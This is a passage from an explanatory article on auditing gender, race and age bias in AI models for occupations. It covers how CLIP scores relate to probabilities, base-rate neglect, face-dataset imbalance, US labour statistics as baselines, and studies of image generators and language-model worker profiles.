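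The same arithmetic complicates a direct comparison with the workforce. For "nurse", an accurate model could return anything from roughly the workforce share of women up to 100%, depending on how much the faces reveal besides gender. So the models in the healthcare audit weren't necessarily exaggerating when they returned about 8 percentage points more women than the US nursing workforce has. The result for paediatricians is harder to explain as accurate ranking by gender, which would favour women because most US paediatricians are women. The models returned mostly men.

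### What a CLIP score estimates

The argument so far assumes that a model ranks faces by the chance that each person has the job. There is a mathematical reason to expect CLIP-type models to do roughly this.

With unlimited image-text pairs, CLIP's training error is lowest when its match score equals the pointwise mutual information plus a constant, a result restated in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024). Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of the ratio between how often an image and a text occur together and how often they would if paired at random.

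Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, write the relation for a fixed text *t* as

$$\frac{p(x\mid t)}{p(x)}=\frac{e^{a\,s(x,t)}}{Z(t)}$$

Here *s(x,t)* is the cosine similarity between image *x* and text *t*, *a* is a scaling factor, and *Z(t)* is the same for every image. By Bayes' rule, the left side equals *p(t | x)/p(t)*. Since *p(t)* is also the same for every image, sorting photographs by their similarity to "Photo of a nurse" sorts them by *p(t | x)*, the chance that a photograph would come with that caption. An ideal CLIP model therefore ranks by something like P(nurse | face), not P(face | nurse).

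The formula also shows that a small difference in scores can reflect a large difference in rates. Uchiyama and colleagues put the scaling factor of CLIP-like models at close to 100. If photographs of women are 7.3 times as likely as photographs of men to carry the caption, the difference in cosine similarity is ln(7.3)/100, or about 0.02, which is enough to put one group ahead of the other in a ranking.

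An auditor could use the same relation to compare the model with the workforce more fairly. The auditor would weight every face by *e* raised to the power *a·s* and add up the weights for women and for men, instead of counting the top 100 faces. This is the proportional draw from the nurse example, and for an accurate model it would give a share of women near that in the workforce. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* reports that the training part of FairFace is 47% female, so the auditor would need to make a slight correction. Without it, the draw would contain just under 87% women instead of 88%.

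Several problems limit how far the formula can be relied on. Its probabilities describe captions on web pictures, so a model could learn them perfectly and still be wrong about the workforce. Uchiyama and colleagues call it a "strong assumption" that a model's ratios equal those in its training data, and warn that modelling errors may distort the model's ratios. Uesaka and colleagues explain that this can happen because training may not find the best solution, or because a single vector for each image and each text may be too simple to represent every relationship between them. Tightly cropped faces are also unusual web pictures, so the fit may be worse for them than for the whole scenes that make up much of the training data.

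A group can also score higher for reasons unrelated to the job. When Hausladen and colleagues compared faces with neutral phrases such as "a photo of a person", Asian women scored significantly higher than other groups and Black men significantly lower. Part of any gap between groups for "Photo of a nurse" could therefore come from the words "photo of a". Hausladen and colleagues subtracted each face's score for the neutral phrase to correct for this, and an audit of job titles could do the same.

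### How a short list magnifies a small gap

In practice, the scores of women and men in a face collection overlap, because faces also differ in expression, hair, background and much else. A short list taken from the top of the ranking can still contain far more of one gender than the other.

Suppose a collection has equal numbers of women and men, the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, and the women's average is half a standard deviation higher. This is a modest gap. If we picked one woman and one man at random, the woman would have the higher score about 64% of the time. But the share of women rises steadily as the list gets shorter:

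| Part of the ranking kept | Women |
|---|---|
| Top 50% | 60% |
| Top 10% | 71% |
| Top 1% | 80% |
| Top 0.1% | 85% |

This happens because bell curves thin out quickly at the ends. Both groups have plenty of people near the middle, but far above both averages, the curve for the lower-scoring group has fallen much further, so few of its members are left.

The size of the collection matters as much as the length of the list. *MiVOLO*, a 2023 study of age and gender estimation, counts 86,744 training images and 10,954 validation images in FairFace. A top 100 is the top 0.9% of the validation images but only the top 0.09% of all 108,501 faces. With the half-deviation gap, the same model would return about 80 women from the smaller collection and 85 from the larger one. Two audits of the same model could therefore report different amounts of bias even if neither made a mistake.

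If women's and men's scores for "nurse" each follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.9 standard deviations between their averages would make women about 96% of the top 0.1%, close to the average share the audited models returned. But a randomly chosen woman would outscore a randomly chosen man only about 74% of the time. A top 100 made up almost entirely of women therefore doesn't show that the models rate almost every woman as a better match for "nurse" than almost every man.

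These figures are illustrations, since real scores may not follow a bell curve so far from the average. An auditor can avoid assuming a shape by reporting how often a randomly chosen woman outscores a randomly chosen man. This measure uses every face in the collection and does not depend on *k*.

### Balancing groups of different sizes

Gender is a fairly simple case because the workforce has about as many women as men. Racial groups are less equal in size, so a balanced face set changes their proportions much more, which affects what an accurate model should return.

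Suppose a group makes up 6% of the workforce and 18% of doctors. A group's representation ratio is its share of the job divided by its share of the population considered, which here is the workforce. This group's ratio is 18/6 = 3. Everyone else makes up 94% of the workforce and 82% of doctors, a ratio of about 0.87. A worker in the group is about 3.4 times as likely to be a doctor as a worker outside it.

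A balanced set with two groups contains equal numbers of each. If an accurate model draws faces in proportion to each person's chance of being a doctor, the smaller group's share of the draw is

$$\frac{3}{3+0.87}\approx 0.77$$

The general rule for a balanced set is that a group's expected share is its representation ratio divided by the sum of all the groups' ratios:

$$\text{share}_g=\frac{R_g}{\sum_h R_h},\qquad R_g=\frac{P(g\mid\text{job})}{P(g)}$$

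So a group with 18% of the doctors fills 77% of the draw, although the model's beliefs are exactly right. An auditor using equal shares would expect 50% and wrongly conclude that the model was biased. One using workforce shares would expect 18% and wrongly conclude that the model had exaggerated the group's presence more than fourfold.

This may help explain why the healthcare audit found so many Indian faces among its doctors. In the figures published by Siddiqui and colleagues, Indian faces average 29% of the results for the 14 doctor and dentist roles, twice an equal share. If Indian people make up a larger share of doctors in web pictures than of people in all web pictures, an accurate model would favour Indian faces for those roles. With seven equal groups, if one has a ratio of 3 and the other six each have 0.87, the first would fill about 36% of a proportional draw.

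Nobody has tested this explanation, and the rest of the audit only partly supports it. Indian faces average a lower share of the results for the 19 other roles, at 19%, and make up 5.5% for medical records clerks. But they make up 31% for ambulance drivers and 32% for ward attendants, about as high as for surgeons. The explanation works for those two jobs only if Indian people are just as overrepresented in pictures of ambulance drivers and ward attendants.

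That is possible because the relevant ratios are those in the captioned pictures, which may differ greatly from those in any country's workforce. Kärkkäinen and Joo point out that the online sources behind most face collections show mainly White people. If Indian people are a small share of web pictures overall, even a moderate share of the pictures captioned with a job title gives them a high ratio. Some of the titles may also be more common in captions written in India. To test the idea, researchers would have to divide each group's share of the training pictures captioned with a given title by its share of all the training pictures.

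### People make the same inversion

Reading P(woman | nurse) as if it were P(nurse | woman) is a common mistake in human reasoning. Base-rate neglect is psychologists' term for giving too little weight to how common something is in general. *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect* (Stengard, Juslin and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual example, a cancer test. People who hear that a patient has tested positive often overestimate the chance that the patient has cancer, because they pay too little attention to how rare the cancer is.

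Hagmann, Sajons and Tinsley (2025) showed in *Base Rate Neglect as a Source of Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* that the same error can produce discrimination in hiring. They ran four preregistered experiments with 9,002 participants in total. In one, participants learned the true gender mix of the top performers in a mostly male pool of candidates. This made them less likely to hire women, even though the women and men in the pool performed equally well.

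An accurate statistic could mislead people. If a pool has 80 men and 20 women with the same distribution of ability, the top 10 performers would typically be 8 men and 2 women. Someone who hears that 80% of the top performers are men may infer that men are better, even though 10% of each group made the top 10.

Another experiment used a pool of candidates with the racial mix of the US population. Participants who learned the racial make-up of its top performers became less likely to hire non-White candidates who had performed better. Hagmann and colleagues also tested whether participants were using the information as an excuse to favour a group, and concluded that they were instead making a statistical error. When participants could choose what information to see, they sought out the misleading facts about top performers disproportionately often, so the discrimination continued.

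Economists call this inaccurate statistical discrimination. The facts the participants received were all correct, but the figure they had was for a different conditional probability from the one they needed.

The participants should have divided each group's share of the top performers by its share of the pool. For the imaginary pool, that gives 80/80 = 1 for men and 20/20 = 1 for women, so neither group is more likely to excel. A balanced face set makes this division unnecessary because it contains as many faces from small groups as from large ones. An accurate model that picked top performers from a balanced set would pick women and men equally often.

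Balanced sets are well suited to testing whether a model links a job more strongly with members of one group than with members of another, person for person. An auditor would be wrong to read the result as the model's estimate of who makes up the profession. To get that estimate, the auditor has to multiply each group's share of a proportional draw by the group's share of the population, then rescale the results so they add up to 100%. In the doctors example, this turns the 77% back into 18%.

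### Age, smiles and lighting

All of this assumes that the face set is balanced. FairFace is close to balanced by race and gender, but far from balanced by age. In *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models*, Krug and Stober (2025) counted 25,598 people aged 20 to 29 among the 86,744 faces in FairFace's training set, but only 842 aged 70 or over. Combinations of race, gender and age are even more uneven, ranging from 2,972 White women in their twenties to 22 Middle Eastern women aged 70 or over.

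In *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025) measure this kind of balance by dividing the size of the smallest age, race and gender group by the size of the largest, so a perfectly even collection scores 1. On Krug and Stober's counts, FairFace would score about 0.007. Bahiru and colleagues still rated it one of the two best-balanced of five widely used face collections, with its main weaknesses at the youngest and oldest ages.

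The imbalance in the collection may account for a good part of the age bias that the healthcare audit found. The audit's ideal was a third of the faces in each of its three age bands, but in FairFace's training labels, about 25% of the faces are under 20, 64% are aged 20 to 49, and 11% are 50 or over. A random draw from these faces would therefore score about 0.056 on the audit's scale, while the models' average result for surgeons scores about 0.126.

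For older people, the conclusion reverses. On average, 16% of the faces the models returned for "surgeon" looked 50 or over. Siddiqui and colleagues interpret this as underrepresentation because it is about half the one-third share that equal representation would give, but only 11% of the faces in the collection looked that old. Relative to the collection, older faces were overrepresented in the results for most of the healthcare jobs in the audit. As an accurate model should, the models did select against young faces, which were 4.5% of the results for "surgeon" but a quarter of the collection.

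An auditor can correct for this by using the collection's own age mix as the baseline for a model that ignores age, or by evening out the collection first. Krug and Stober capped each combination of age, race and gender at 640 images, which reduced the imbalance but didn't remove it, because many combinations have far fewer.

A collection with balanced counts could still mislead, because photographs differ in ways that nobody has labelled. Hausladen and colleagues studied this with 18,000 computer-generated faces in which age, gender, race, smiling, lighting and pose varied independently. They compared the faces with words for social traits, such as "friendly", instead of job titles. Smiling shifted CLIP's scores more than age did, and lighting shifted them about as much as age. The largest differences were between individuals of the same race and gender.

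In ordinary photographs, these features may correlate with group membership. If the women in FairFace smile more than the men, for instance, and web pictures of nurses tend to show people smiling, a model that responded only to smiles would still return mostly women for "nurse". The auditor would see a gender skew, and it would harm people just as much whatever its cause, but a correction aimed at gender might miss that cause. Kärkkäinen and Joo accept that no one can balance every combination of features in photographs taken outside a laboratory. Generated faces avoid much of the problem, but they test the model on people who do not exist.

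### Photographs with job labels

Unlike FairFace, some datasets label each person's role, such as hairdresser or farmer, so an auditor can count a model's errors. The fairness benchmark *FACET* (2023) has 32,000 images of 50,000 people, and its annotators recorded each person's role and perceived gender, age group and skin tone. These labels are judgements about pictures, not employment records.

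The pictures also contain individuating information (evidence about one person), such as a uniform or the tools they are holding, so a model does not have to rely on group averages as it does with a bare face. If its answers still differ between women and men who do the same job, the difference is harder to explain by a lack of evidence.

*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of test on one CLIP-type model trained on LAION-2B. The test used 25,416 FACET images covering 42 roles. The model chose one of the 42 labels for each person and was right 64.3% of the time. For 19 roles, the labels it gave to women and men differed by more than chance could explain, while only 7 roles showed such differences by age.

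| Actual role | Label from the model | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Doctor | 37.2% | 13.4% |
| Doctor | Nurse | 39.4% | 78.2% |
| Nurse | Nurse | 44.9% | 83.1% |
| Nurse | Doctor | 20.1% | 3.1% |
| Craftsman | Craftsman | 41.5% | 31.6% |
| Craftsman | Seller | 14.2% | 38.6% |

The model mislabelled female doctors as nurses about twice as often as male doctors, and male nurses as doctors more than six times as often as female nurses. These errors are more informative than a skewed top 100, because each label is wrong about a particular person, whichever baseline the auditor prefers.

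The test still does not show that the model's beliefs about the groups are false. Suppose a hospital has three nurses for every doctor, and women are 88% of its nurses and 40% of its doctors. It has 6.6 female nurses for every female doctor, but only 0.6 male nurses for every male doctor. Suppose also that white coats are four times as common among the doctors as among the nurses, and that a photograph shows someone wearing one. There is still a 62% chance that the person is a nurse if she is a woman, but an 87% chance that the person is a doctor if he is a man.

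A model that used all this information to maximize its accuracy would label every woman in a white coat a nurse and every man in one a doctor. It would mislabel every female doctor and every male nurse in a white coat. With clearer evidence, such as something in the picture 20 times as common among doctors as among nurses, the best answer would be "doctor" for both women and men.

Accurate beliefs of this kind could explain part, but not all, of the pattern that Yasser and colleagues found. The model labeled male doctors "nurse" slightly more often than "doctor", which suggests that it overused "nurse" for medical pictures in general. The test also included 180 male and 179 female doctors, so a model relying on the gender mix of some outside workforce would have used the wrong base rate for these photographs.

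Yasser and colleagues also looked for the part of the model responsible. They picked out four of its 384 attention heads, small components that combine information from different parts of a picture, because these four seemed to carry information about gender. They then replaced the output of those heads with its average over all the images, so that it no longer varied between pictures. The share of female doctors labelled as nurses fell from 78.2% to 55.3%, and the share labelled correctly rose from 13.4% to 29.6%. The results for male doctors hardly changed.

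However, accuracy for nurses fell by 5.4 percentage points, which suggests that the model had identified some of them correctly because they looked like women. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 64.3% to 64.7%, whereas disabling randomly chosen heads from the same layers did not improve it. The researchers had chosen the targeted heads partly by their effect on these same images, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. Still, the gain suggests that this model relied too much on apparent gender when photographs contained other evidence.

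## How closely models match the workforce, and which workforce

Models that generate pictures or text allow a more direct comparison with the workforce than a balanced face set does. An auditor can ask one for 100 pictures or written profiles of nurses and compare the share of women among them with the share among working nurses. The comparison is only as good as the official figure, which US studies usually take from one table.

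### What the official table leaves out

The table is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*. It summarises a year of the Current Population Survey, a monthly US government survey of a sample of households. For each job, it lists the number of people employed and the percentages who are women, White, Black, Asian, and Hispanic or Latino. In the 2019 table, the 157.5 million workers across all jobs were 47.0% women, 77.7% White, 12.3% Black, 6.5% Asian and 17.6% Hispanic or Latino.

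The four racial and ethnic percentages add up to 114% because Hispanic people also appear in the racial columns. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational employment by race and ethnicity, 2011* (2012), 93% of Hispanics were White in 2011, 3% were Black and 1% were Asian. If the same split held in 2019, about 16 points of the 77.7% White share were Hispanic, and non-Hispanic White people were about 61% of the workforce. Audits usually give each person in a picture a single label, so someone labelled Latino doesn't also count as White. An auditor who used 77.7% as the baseline would therefore find about 16 points too few White people in a set of pictures that matched the workforce exactly.

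FairFace's seven groups don't match these columns. Its Indian, East Asian and Southeast Asian groups all fall under Asian in the official table, while Middle Eastern people have no column because US labour statistics have counted them as White. In the healthcare audit by Siddiqui and colleagues, 57.5% of the faces for "surgeon" would go in the Asian column. FairFace's labels also record how a face looks to strangers, whereas people in the survey state their own race or that of someone in their household.

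The table doesn't combine race and gender either, so an auditor can't use it to find out how many surgeons are Black women. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by occupation, race, Hispanic or Latino ethnicity, and sex* does combine them, but for broad groups of jobs that are far too coarse for judging pictures of surgeons. One group, management and professional work, employed 48.7% of working women and 39.5% of working men in 2024.

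According to USAFacts' *How many nurses are there in the US?*, demographic shares are unavailable for jobs with fewer than 50,000 workers. The 2025 averages also cover only 11 months, because the federal shutdown that year left October without data.

Even a large category may not match the word in a prompt. Gupta and Brown use a figure of 48% women for scientists, which combines physicists (about 20% women), biologists (about 50%) and psychologists (about 75%). A generator that always drew a physicist when asked for a scientist could match the gender mix of physicists and still seem to show 28 points too few women.

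### US figures and world figures

A request for a picture of a welder usually names no country, so the US workforce is only one possible baseline. Contreras asked 13 commercial image generators for one picture each of people in 75 jobs, and compared the results with both US and worldwide figures:

| Kind of job | Men in the pictures | Men in the US workforce | Men worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 93.0% | 81.1% | 84.5% |
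| No strong stereotype | 68.3% | 49.8% | 52.8% |
| Stereotypically female | 22.5% | 17.0% | 19.7% |

In every row, the pictures show a larger share of men than either the US or the world workforce figures. Using the world figures instead of the US ones reduces the excess by about 3 points in each row. For stereotypically female jobs, it falls from 5.5 points to 2.8, and neither gap is statistically significant. Contreras describes these gaps as a shortage of men, but the paper's averages show a surplus.

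One model, Google's Imagen 4 Fast, very slightly amplifies stereotypes when compared with the US workforce but slightly reduces them when compared with the world workforce. Contreras scores each model by how much further its pictures are from an even split between men and women than the workforce is, in percentage terms, and averages the scores for stereotypically male and female jobs. Imagen 4 Fast scores +0.6% against US figures and −2.0% against world figures. The change of sign means little statistically, because the model produced only 25 pictures for each kind of job, and one more man among the stereotypically male jobs would have raised its score by about 6 points.

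A more serious flaw in the score is that a model can do nearly perfectly while consistently drawing too many men. Imagen 4 Fast drew men in 88% of its pictures of stereotypically male jobs and 24% of its pictures of stereotypically female jobs, both about 7 points above men's share of the US workforce in those jobs. The excess counts as amplification for the first group (+22%) and as reduction for the second (−21%), so the average is close to zero, which would be a perfect score.

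The other 12 models kept the same sign under both baselines. The baselines are rather rough. Contreras had four language models look up the labour statistics and took the median of their answers, and the world figures had an average of only 2.4 estimates per job. Contreras also works for Aymara, the company whose software wrote the prompts and judged the pictures, although a human rater agreed with the software on 135 of 140 pictures.

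### Separating shift from exaggeration

The Imagen score does not distinguish between two kinds of error, shift and exaggeration. Shift is a model's tendency to show a group more or less often across all jobs than its share of the workforce would predict. Exaggeration is a model's tendency to make already lopsided jobs more lopsided. Researchers separate the two with a regression, which fits a curve relating a group's share of the model's output for each job to its share of that job's workforce.

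The calculation is simplest with odds. If women are 80% of a job, the odds that a worker there is a woman are 80 to 20, or 4. Let *w* be the share of women in the workforce and *m* the share in the model's output. Then

$$\ln\frac{m}{1-m}=\alpha+\beta\,\ln\frac{w}{1-w}$$

A perfect match has α = 0 and β = 1. The shift, α, is negative if the model shows too few women overall. The exaggeration is measured by β, and when it is above 1, the model pushes mostly female jobs towards 100% women and mostly male jobs towards 0%. The stereotype formula of Bordalo and co-authors gives a line of this kind with slope 1 + θ.

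The table shows what happens if a model halves the odds of showing a woman (α = −0.69), squares them (β = 2), or squares them and then halves the result:

| Women in the workforce | Shift only | Exaggeration only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| 30% | 18% | 16% | 8% |
| 50% | 33% | 50% | 33% |
| 70% | 54% | 84% | 73% |
| 90% | 82% | 99% | 98% |

On a graph with the workforce share on the horizontal axis and the model's share on the vertical axis, a perfect match is a diagonal line. Shift alone gives a curve below the diagonal, or above it if the model favours women. Exaggeration alone gives an S-shaped curve that stays near 0% for mostly male jobs, rises steeply in the middle and flattens near 100% for mostly female jobs. When a model exaggerates and also shifts towards men, the two errors add up in mostly male jobs and work against each other in mostly female ones. In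 the last column, they nearly cancel at 70%.

Contreras's averages fit this pattern well. A line through the results for stereotypically male and female jobs, this time using the odds of showing a man, has α = 0.76 and β = 1.26 with US figures. It predicts 68% men for the jobs with no strong stereotype, almost exactly what the generators drew. With world figures, α falls to 0.49 but β is still 1.23. These are rough estimates from group averages, but they suggest that the choice of US or world figures mainly affects how far the generators seem to favour men, and has little effect on how much they exaggerate.

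### Profiles written by four language models

Van der Linden and colleagues applied a regression of this kind to more than 1.5 million short profiles of imaginary workers in 41 jobs. GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium wrote the profiles, including each worker's gender and ethnicity. Because these models were producing text, the results may not carry over to models that rank or draw pictures. But the prompt asked for workers "in the United States", so the US workforce is a more suitable baseline here than for most picture requests.

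The models hardly varied gender within a job. In the typical job, all profiles from DeepSeek and Mistral had the same gender, as did 99% of those from GPT-4 and 89% of those from Gemini.

This doesn't necessarily mean the models have exaggerated beliefs. Each request came in a separate session, so a model could not balance one profile against another. If it gave the most likely gender each time, even accurate beliefs would produce the most extreme S-curve possible, with a sudden jump where women reach half of the workforce.

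However, choosing the most likely gender can't explain the 27 of 164 combinations of job and model in which most profiles had the gender that is in the minority in the real job. In 20 of those 27, the models turned a mostly male job into a mostly female one. For example, women are 23% of US chefs but 59% to 100% of the chefs in the profiles, depending on the model. Gemini made 85% of its software developers women, compared with 20% in the workforce, and 78% of its engineers, compared with 15%. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that safety measures in some models, such as Gemini's tuning for diversity, may have overcorrected.

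Their estimates of the overall gender shift conflict. They measured it at the median job, where women are about 36% of the workforce. The published coefficients also imply a tipping point for each model, the workforce share at which its profiles change from mostly men to mostly women:

| Model | Shift towards women at the median job | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +10.7 points | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +9.1 points | 37% |
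| Mistral-medium | +6.9 points | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 | −7.6 points | 50% |
| All four pooled | −6.1 points | 42% |

Three of the four models show too many women at the median job, and the four separate estimates average about +5 points, yet the pooled estimate shows too few women. This may be because the regression gives less weight to jobs far from the fitted curve, and pooling the models changes which jobs those are.

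The result also depends heavily on which point of the curve one measures. The pooled curve gives 30% women for a job that is actually 36% female, but 73% for a job that is 50% female. One could therefore use the same curve to argue that the models show too few women or too many. The evidence for exaggeration is more consistent, because all four models have steeper curves than a perfect match would produce, though Gemini's is only barely steeper.

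### Racial gaps and overlapping categories

The racial gaps in these profiles are larger than the gender gaps. On average across jobs and models, White workers fell short of their workforce share by about 31 percentage points and Black workers by about 9, while Hispanic workers exceeded theirs by about 17 and Asian workers by about 12.

Around half of the White shortfall may come from overlapping categories in the official table, which can count a worker as both Hispanic and White. Fewer than 1% of the profiles listed more than one race or ethnicity, so a worker described as Hispanic almost never also counted as White. Based on the 2019 figures for the whole workforce, this difference alone would make an accurate set of profiles look 16 percentage points short of White workers.

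Van der Linden and colleagues interpret the lack of double labels as a near-complete erasure of mixed-race people. They estimate, for example, that about a third of US cooks have more than one label in the official figures. But many of those cooks are probably Hispanic people whom the table also counts as White and who may not consider themselves mixed-race.

The overlap between Hispanic and Black workers is too small to explain the shortage of Black workers in the models' output. Only about 3% of Hispanics were also Black in 2011, or half a percentage point of the workforce. Black people make up about 12% of workers, so a 9-point shortfall leaves out most of them. All four models showed the shortfall, and GPT-4 described Black people mainly in a few jobs, such as security guard and bus driver. In the regression, the models understate how much the share of Black workers varies between jobs,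 but only because that share stays close to zero in most jobs.

The average surplus of Asian workers in GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral came from particular jobs. At the median job, all three models showed an Asian share 3 to 4 points below the workforce figure. But Mistral's Asian share was 87 points too high among biologists, and DeepSeek's was 82 points too high among librarians. All four models stereotyped housekeepers as Hispanic, with a Hispanic share about 48 points above the workforce figure.

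The overlap between the White and Hispanic categories also affects comparisons with generated images. Gupta and Brown's software classified 59.1% of the people in their Stable Diffusion images as White. That is 19 points below the 77.7% in the official table but only about 2 points below the estimate for non-Hispanic White workers. Neither figure is an exact baseline, because the images covered 20 selected jobs rather than the whole workforce.

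### Image generators that leave women out

Gupta and Brown tested whether newer versions of Stable Diffusion match the workforce better. They generated 8,000 images, using five differently worded prompts for each job. Ten of the jobs were historically male and ten historically female. Men appeared in 76.4% of all images and in 57.6% of those showing historically female jobs.

Their abstract puts the average shortfall of women at 20 to 46 points, but this range combines two sets of averages. Over all 20 jobs, the shortfall was between 20 and 31 points, and only the historically female jobs had averages as high as 46:

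| Version of Stable Diffusion | Shortfall of women, all 20 jobs | Shortfall of women, historically female jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 27.1 points | 41.1 points |
| 2.1 | 27.6 points | 39.8 points |
| XL | 31.2 points | 45.9 points |
| 3 Medium | 20.4 points | 26.0 points |

The newest version matched the workforce most closely, but the version before it matched least closely. The gap was even larger for some occupations. Women are 82% of US social workers but only 22% of the social workers that version 2.1 generated.

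A general shift toward men fits these results much better than exaggerated stereotypes do. In the workforce, women average about 20% of the historically male jobs on the list and 81% of the historically female ones. In the images, they average about 5% and 42%. A line through these two points has β = 0.94, so there is almost no exaggeration, but the shift is so strong that a job with equal numbers of women and men would come out about 16% female. An auditor who looked only at firefighters and engineers would probably have blamed stereotypes about those jobs, even though the models underrepresented women in almost every job.

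DeepFace software classified the images, and one of the researchers checked its labels for only 50 of them, agreeing with 48. An error rate that low could not produce gaps this large. Prompt wording is a bigger source of uncertainty, and the results for version 3 Medium varied more between prompts than those of its predecessors.

Image generators don't all have this shift. Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala (2025), in *The Digital Mirror*, compared OpenAI's DALL·E 3 with Ideogram, a generator that people could use for free. They requested four pictures of each of 85 jobs from both systems in spring 2024, discarded those without a usable face, and sorted the jobs by the share of women in the Finnish workforce:

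| Women in the Finnish workforce | Women in Ideogram's pictures | Women in DALL·E 3's pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | 98.3% | 46.8% |
| 60–90% | 64.8% | 8.9% |
| 40–60% | 48.4% | 3.2% |
| 10–40% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| Under 10% | 7.6% | 1.8% |

Ideogram's share falls within the official range in every row, while DALL·E 3 drew mostly men even for jobs in which more than 90% of workers are women. Ideogram's results are good evidence that a generator can avoid a large shift towards men. They are weaker evidence that Ideogram was accurate, because some of the ranges are 30 points wide and each combines many jobs. A generator could draw only women for half of the jobs in a range and only men for the rest, and its overall share could still be in the middle of that range.

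The researchers also prompted the two systems differently. Ideogram got only the job title and returned four pictures at once, but they had to ask DALL·E 3 repeatedly through ChatGPT. Both systems are now old. In Contreras's 2025 test, OpenAI's later GPT Image 1 drew men in only 16% of its pictures of stereotypically female jobs, but in 88% of its pictures of jobs with no strong stereotype. Its results were therefore close to the workforce for mostly female jobs, but it still heavily overrepresented men in jobs where the workforce is balanced.

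### From web pictures to model output

Girrbach and colleagues found that the mix of women and men pictured with a word in LAION-400M predicts roughly 60% to 70% of the variation in gender associations in CLIP and Stable Diffusion. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models. Allowing for a curved relation instead of a straight line explained only one to three percentage points more, so an S-curve would account for little of the remaining variation.

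This result doesn't rule out the workforce as the underlying source. If web pictures roughly follow who does each job, a model trained on them will resemble both the pictures and the workforce. A strong correlation also doesn't measure whether the model leans further towards one gender overall, since it could favour men more than its training data does, by the same amount for every word, and still correlate perfectly with that data.

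The overall share of men in web images does not seem large enough to explain Stable Diffusion's shift. Among the people in LAION-400M whom the classifiers labelled as men or women, about 55% were men, close to the 53% in the US workforce in 2019. Yet men appeared in 77% of Gupta and Brown's images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was trained on a related dataset.

In an earlier study, *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) asked why a model that learns to fit its data would exaggerate the patterns in it. They compared pictures generated by Stable Diffusion with the pictures it was trained on. For each of 62 jobs, they measured how far the share of women was from 50% in each set, then subtracted the training figure from the generated one. The difference averaged 12.57 percentage points, which looks like considerable exaggeration.

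Most of it disappeared once they compared like with like. Captions often mention a person's gender, especially when it is unusual for the job. In the training data, 68% of the captions for female mechanics mentioned gender, compared with 30% of those for male mechanics. Pictures with captions such as "female mechanic" raise the share of women in the training data, but a prompt that just says "mechanic" more closely resembles the captions that don't mention gender. Seshadri and colleagues therefore narrowed the comparison in stages:

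| Training captions used for the comparison | Exaggeration |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the job | 12.57 points |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 points |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 points |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 points |
| Captions used word for word as the prompts | 0.68 points |

The difference in the last row is small partly because many of those captions specified which gender to draw. For captions without gender words, the difference was still small, at 2.05 points.

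However, Seshadri and colleagues left out jobs in which the majority changed from women to men, or the reverse, between the training pictures and the generated ones. A strong shift toward one gender produces such reversals, and Gupta and Brown later found many mostly female jobs that Stable Diffusion had turned mostly male. The 2023 study is therefore good evidence that the model adds little exaggeration of its own, but it can't rule out a shift.

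### Where the web and the workforce disagree

Online pictures of jobs show slightly more men than the workforce does. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, collected the top 100 Google Images results for thousands of job titles and social roles, and had people label the gender of each face. They matched 685 of the titles to US labour statistics for 2019. On average across these jobs, men made up 54% of the workforce and 57.5% of the faces in the pictures (0.08 and 0.15 on the paper's scale from −1, all women, to 1, all men).

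This modest shift is in the same direction as most of the image generators' shifts but much smaller than Stable Diffusion's. Google's results are not a random sample of the web, so the training pictures could lean further towards men. The medium also makes a difference. The same jobs were neutral on average in a large collection of Google News text, although the researchers measured that by which words occur near each other, not as a share of people.

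Gender shares are a poor test of whether models learn from the web or the workforce, because mostly the same jobs are male-dominated or female-dominated in both. Age is a better test. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found no systematic age difference between women and men in the US workforce, but women were consistently younger than men in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. The gap was 6.5 years among celebrities pictured on the film site IMDb.

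Google's pictures could be compared with official data only by industry, because no US figures give age and gender together for individual occupations. In sales, production and service work, women were older than men in every year examined, but Google's pictures showed the men as older.

The models match the web on this point. When Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT write CVs for 54 jobs, it made applicants with women's names 1.6 years younger than those with men's names and gave the women almost a year less experience. Ideogram has a similar skew, even though the gender mix in its images was close to Finland's. Leppälampi and colleagues found wrinkles or grey hair on 45% of the men it drew and 19% of the women. Learning the make-up of the workforce would not lead a model to produce either gap.

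Models therefore probably learn the web's rate, which resembles the workforce's only as far as web pictures and text do. But the web doesn't have a single rate for each job. In the training data that Seshadri and colleagues examined, women were 25% of the engineers overall, 40% of those whose captions mentioned gender and 10% of the rest. When the prompt was just a job title, women were also 10% of the engineers Stable Diffusion drew. The relevant rate seems to be the one for captions that resemble the prompt, which helps explain why slightly different wording can change the result so much.

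Training data alone also doesn't determine how often a model associates a job with men or women. One CLIP model can associate dermatologists mostly with men while another trained on the same pictures doesn't. Developers can then change the rate, as they may have done for Gemini's depictions of engineers. An auditor who finds that a model matches US figures for one job and one prompt therefore has little reason to expect a match for another job or prompt.

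## Whether belief can be told from taste in a model

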